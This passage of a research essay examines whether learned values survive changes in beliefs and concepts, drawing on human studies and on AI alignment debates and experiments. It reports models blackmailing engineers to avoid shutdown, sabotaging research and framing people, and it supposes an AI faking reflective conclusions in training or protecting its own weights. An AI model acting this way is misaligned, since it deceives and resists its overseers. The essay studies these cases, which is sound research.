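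A middle position could mean that people keep part of what they valued, or that those who leave never valued it as strongly. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure values before people leave their faith. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, did this with 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left within three years. The leavers' values changed in much the same way as the stayers' did, except that the leavers came to care more about stimulation.

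The two groups already differed at the start, which weakens this evidence that values survive. *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that the future leavers cared less about tradition, conformity and benevolence, and more about pleasure, power and directing their own lives. Either their values had begun to change before the first survey, or people with such values are more likely to leave.

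Other studies also suggest that faith fades gradually. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, followed about 20,000 Dutch adults over eleven waves, including 450 who left Christianity. The leavers' religious beliefs and practices declined before, during and after they left. Their personalities changed only slightly and their well-being not at all, but the study did not track their values. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, found that among 502 people in Germany and the United States, low religiosity predicted leaving their religion about eight years later. If God drops out of a person's world model this slowly, comparing the years just before and after they leave will miss much of the change.

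Many people who leave a religion continue to believe. Pew Research Center (2024) found that most religiously unaffiliated Americans believe in God or another higher power. In a study from Bielefeld University, about four in ten people who had left a religion without joining another religious organisation still practised their religion in private. For these people, leaving may have changed their social identity more than their beliefs about what exists.

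There is a further problem with using these studies to support Turner. God may have been a believer's reason to be kind or to volunteer, but those values are directed at other people, and someone who stops believing in God still believes that other people exist. Devotion to God does lose its object, and the Dutch leavers gradually gave it up. The studies therefore suggest that a value can last for at least some years after a person loses one of the beliefs that supported it, but they give little reason to think it can last once the person stops believing in the thing it was about.

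Losing religious faith may also be painful. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* links leaving the faith to anxiety, which was strongest among those who had considered religion highly central to their lives. In interviews, the adolescents described fears of divine punishment and social rejection that later gave way to indifference.

### People who doubt free will

One advantage of experiments on free will is that researchers can try to change the belief themselves. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some participants read a passage by Francis Crick that argued against free will, while others read a neutral passage from the same book. Zwaan, who worked on a replication, describes the task that followed in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2013). Participants had to solve twenty arithmetic problems in their heads. The experimenters told them that,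 because of a programming glitch, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Letting the answer appear counted as cheating, and participants who had read the passage against free will did so more often. This suggested that people's honesty depends partly on what they believe about the causes of their choices.

FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three later attempts to reproduce the result, all of which failed. In one, reported in *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested 621 people and found a difference in cheating of only 0.076 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.22). However, the texts had no clear effect on belief in free will either (0.064 standard deviations, interval from −0.087 to 0.22), so the experiment could not show what happens when that belief weakens.

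*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combines 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Overall, the texts, statements and videos weakened belief in free will and strengthened belief in determinism, but there was no evidence that this affected how people behaved. This result is more informative than the failed replications because here the participants' beliefs did change. But scoring lower on a questionnaire after reading a text is very different from living without any belief in free will.

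It is also unclear what these people would have lost. Genschow and colleagues cite research suggesting that many laypeople see no conflict between free will and determinism. For them, learning that choices have causes is learning what free will consists of, much like learning that heat is moving particles. Somebody who values an *uncaused* will would lose what they valued.

### Calling whatever survives a value

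A commenter on Turner and Pope's opening post doubted that human values are stable at all. On this view, people change in many ways and then call whatever happened to stay the same "our values". The commenter's example was contraception. Wanting sex and having children used to go together, and contraception let people keep the first without the second. Many people now feel that this preserved what really mattered, but people surveyed before contraception would have given mixed answers, and some still disagree.

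Turner said he saw no reason to think people identify their values in this way. He imagined having pills that could give him any values he liked, and understanding what each would do, and asked whether he would really choose one that set him almost completely against his present values. He also rejected the commenter's comparison of contraception to an AI that is supposed to make a company valuable but seizes control of its stock-price ticker. He thought the desires for sex and for children probably came from different kinds of past reward, in which case they may have been two values all along.

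This is a reasonable answer about contraception, but it is an interpretation made after the event. Recording what people value before a discovery and checking the same list afterwards would answer the objection better. Hui and colleagues did roughly this, although their first survey may have come too late. Turner's main example would surely pass this test, since a student starting a course in quantum mechanics would name much the same friends before and after the course.

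The objection is stronger when a value splits, because people can say they had always cared about whichever part they keep. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the parts before the split, when most have had no reason to think about the choice.

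## Does the human case carry over to trained AI?

Human values may hold steady because people have the inborn detectors that one of Turner's readers pointed to, which most AI systems lack. These detectors go on producing pleasure or pain whatever people come to believe. If a student's liking for sweet things weakened during a chemistry lecture on sugar, the next biscuit would restore it. If this explanation is right, the fact that the physicist still cares about friends is only weak evidence that a mind without such detectors would keep its values.

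Turner had replied that reward helps people learn values, which can then oppose that reward. Heroin triggers reward more strongly than almost anything else, yet most people who know this avoid it, because the thought of taking it also brings to mind their health, jobs and families. If people simply valued whatever their detectors reward, knowing about heroin would be enough to make them want it.

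In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, considered how well inborn drives keep producing the intended behaviour over a much longer period. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar and a curiosity about their surroundings, and the design worked in Africa at that time. When she returns in 2025, people still have these drives but satisfy them with Coca-Cola and video game landscapes, and some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. The drives have kept people attached to sweetness, but have done much less to keep them attached to Ev's goal of passing on their genes.

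Byrnes agrees that a person can know about cocaine and not want it. But he thinks cultures drift over time towards whatever triggers the drives most directly, and he worries that this will happen to friendship once AI companions have charming faces and voices. The two explanations make different predictions here. If learned values sustain friendship, people should go on caring about their old friends when a more charming companion arrives, but if the drives sustain it, affection should move to whatever satisfies them best. Perhaps the first prediction will hold for today's adults and the second for children who grow up with AI companions.

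A person whose values drift has years of further rewards to correct them, but an AI's rewards usually end with training, so for an AI the question matters most after that. Suppose an AI learns to value diamonds and, after training, replaces its concept of matter. If Turner is right, the value is already part of how the AI makes plans and may carry over. If human values are stable because of the detectors, the AI no longer has the mechanism that would reattach its value to the new concept.

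The designers could leave the reward switched on, but they would need a detector that stays reliable as the AI grows more capable. One writer on the diamond problem suggests starting from something like a tongue, which tests food chemically and is harder to fool than an eye. Films and games have replaced much of what people look at, whereas synthetic sugar and fat have replaced much less of what they eat. A robot with a tongue for diamond could tell a stone from a picture of one. But eating uses food up, so people need more food to get the reward again. The robot could keep getting its reward by licking the same diamond, so it would have little reason to make another.

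### Soares's objection and Turner's answer

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted in 2022 that Turner's training story would produce a value worth preserving. He argued that a robot rewarded only for approaching diamonds won't learn to think. If the trainers put it in situations that require thinking, the rewards will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the part of its motivation that concerns diamonds is likely to include many correlates of the intended goal, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond.

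Soares expects the real trouble to start when the AI reflects, because its values will then conflict and the result will depend on how it resolves the conflicts. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some could kill as many with a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care as much about people who are out of sight as about those in front of them, or might lower their concern for the people in front of them to match. The stronger feeling does not always win. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may still side with the unease after thinking it over.

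Turner agreed that unwanted correlates were one of his main worries, though he thought fairly simple changes to the training might deal with them. He also saw no harm in the AI having some values besides diamonds. He disagreed about reflection, arguing that an agent motivated mainly by diamonds would reject a new goal that led to fewer of them, as it would any other bad plan.

Turner also thought the outcome of a conflict between values was partly predictable. A shard for making staples competes with a diamond shard for energy and materials, but the two can share, for instance by using one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. The pleasure of mocking a rival group is directly opposed to kindness, so it may not survive if kindness guides a person's reflection. He accepted that this needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

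One commenter thought that the values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would have the most influence when an AI first reflected. The diamond shard might then be like the urge to eat ice cream when you see it, which few people would want to build their lives around. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more training context, by having the AI reflect and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That seems worth trying, but an AI that understood its training could learn to report that conclusion without having reached it.

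Some people who work with current models are fairly optimistic about what those models would value after reflection. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Claude's developer Anthropic, compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He calls the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about future models. His judgment is an informed impression, since nobody has carried out such an extrapolation for either.

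### Recognising a diamond afterwards

Turner's answer assumes that the agent can tell how many diamonds a plan will lead to. Write d for the function it uses to count diamonds in a possible future. It accepts a change m to itself only if it expects at least as many diamonds with the change as without it:

E[d | m] ≥ E[d | no change]

Both sides of the inequality use the same d, which applies to the states of the agent's present world model. After an ontological shift, the agent has to count diamonds in new states, so it needs a translated function d∘φ, where φ maps new states to old ones, as in de Blanc's method. If there are two reasonable maps, φ₁ and φ₂, the inequality doesn't determine which one the agent should use. An agent that counts with either one will expect fewer diamonds if it switches to the other.

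In de Blanc's corridor, an agent that had settled on the new cell 4 as its goal would refuse to switch to cell 3, because it would then spend less time in cell 4. An agent that had settled on cell 3 would likewise refuse to switch to cell 4. By Turner's argument, each has a good reason to keep its current goal, so an agent would protect a mistranslated goal as firmly as a correct one.

An ontological shift can also come from evidence rather than from a plan that the agent can turn down, and an agent that refused to learn physics would probably make fewer diamonds. The agent could let an isolated copy learn the physics first, as Turner suggests, and check whether the copy still picks out the same stones. This test would catch a copy that had lost interest in diamonds, but not one that agreed about every stone in the test and disagreed about cases that only the new physics can describe.

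Turner could fairly reply that the agent's learned concept should keep responding to ordinary stones, so the agent would still have a usable d for most of what it meets. How much this helps depends on how many of its later decisions involve ordinary stones. An agent that runs a jewellery workshop would rarely meet unusual cases, but one that is rebuilding matter with a physics it invented might meet them all the time.

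### An AI that keeps revising its concepts

Byrnes expects unusual cases to keep arising. He argues that human knowledge has grown because people produce ideas, reject those that don't make sense, and build on the rest. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. He judged that the public models of the time did not do this to any significant degree, because they lost whatever they worked out after training once the text they were working on ended. An AI that built knowledge this way in every field would repeatedly change its ontology, its ideas and the options open to it.

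Pope and others argue that values should extend to new cases more easily than abilities do, since it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, people can oppose making a deadly plague without knowing how to make one. Byrnes accepts that a firm motivation to do what people want could guide an AI in many kinds of situations, but he doubts it would stay firm through repeated changes in the AI's concepts. One proposal is to find a learned concept such as human flourishing inside the AI and make it the AI's permanent goal. Ev did nothing like this, so human history offers no precedent for it, and Byrnes leans towards pessimism.

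A commenter replied that a lot has survived in Ev's humans. They still avoid pain and injury, though the dangers now include cars. Almost any AI's training would also strongly reinforce a rule against killing people. But an injury from a car is easy to recognise as an injury. The rule against killing would be harder to apply if the AI had to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies of a person kills anybody.

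Repetition also makes the human example weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a value has a 95% chance of surviving each shift and that the shifts are independent. It then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten shifts and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. In reality the shifts may not be independent. A value that has survived several may be unusually robust, or the AI may have become better at translating it, which would fit Pope's idea that learners get practice in carrying values between ontologies. Still, we can't learn much about fifty shifts from a physicist who has been through one or a few.

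An AI may also start with an ontology that doesn't fit it. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, observes that people usually experience themselves as separate persons who persist over time, and that this need not be true of a language model. An AI doesn't have to identify with a single running instance, or age and die as people do. Kulveit thinks it might still come to see itself as people see themselves, because they are shaping AI in their own image.

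Any values that refer to the self would then depend on a borrowed concept. Suppose an AI has picked up a fear of death from human writing, and then learns that many copies of it are running and that ending one conversation doesn't affect the others. It might stop being afraid, or it might start to protect the file that all the copies run from. Turner's robot faced a similar question when it turned out to be a program in a server farm. Kulveit worries that such confusion could cause suffering on a large scale, so losing the fear along with the old ontology might be an improvement.

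### What researchers have changed in experiments

As one critic of shard theory pointed out, values are robust only to a particular range of changes. A model may face a new situation, such as a dilemma unlike any in its training, or acquire a new belief, such as one about how its makers want it to behave. It may also acquire a new ontology, in which the things it valued are made of something else, don't exist, or are split into several things.

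Anthropic's experiments on new situations grew out of a 2025 study in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens of text) | Average rate of misconduct |
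|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%. So what a model learns in one kind of situation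 can affect its behaviour in a very different one, especially if it learns reasons along with actions.

Trained values don't reliably carry over to new situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores without reducing misconduct on separate audits. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a value fails to carry over to an unfamiliar situation in a familiar world, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to an unfamiliar ontology, but a value that does carry over to new situations may still fail to carry over to a new ontology.

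Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model believed by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail test, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, they trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution and then with reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. This is the closest they come to testing whether values persist while a model goes on learning. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The documents were also meant to improve the model's values, whereas people don't study quantum mechanics in order to change how they feel about their friends.

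Two of their results bear on Kulveit's concern about the self. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The trained values seem partly tied to a character called Claude. A model that came to think of itself as something else might lose some of them, even if its concepts of honesty and harm had not changed.

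Turner's claim that an old concept is unlikely to be replaced is about what happens inside the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. They also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

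Both findings fit Turner's expectation that later training builds on old concepts instead of replacing them. But the researchers varied the models' behaviour and access to knowledge, not their ontology. A concept can also stay in a network without guiding the model's behaviour, as the hidden knowledge of cybersecurity appears to. Finding the concept of a diamond after an ontology shift would therefore not prove that a learned value for diamonds had survived.

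Researchers may come to need to examine a model's internals just to notice that its concepts have changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could use a new concept for some time before it appeared in anything people read.

None of these studies gave a model a new ontology and then measured whether its values survived. This is awkward to do with language models because they read about cells, atoms and quantum fields before anyone trains them to be kind, whereas a child loves her grandmother before she hears about cells. A language model therefore already knows about the discoveries in Turner's examples when it is trained to have values.

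Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping one subject out of the early training, using reward to teach the model a value, and then teaching it the subject by prediction alone. For example, they could train a model that had never read about relativity to give equal weight to everyone alive now. They could then train it to predict texts about relativity and ask it who in the Andromeda galaxy should get equal weight, since relativity makes "now" depend on the observer's motion.
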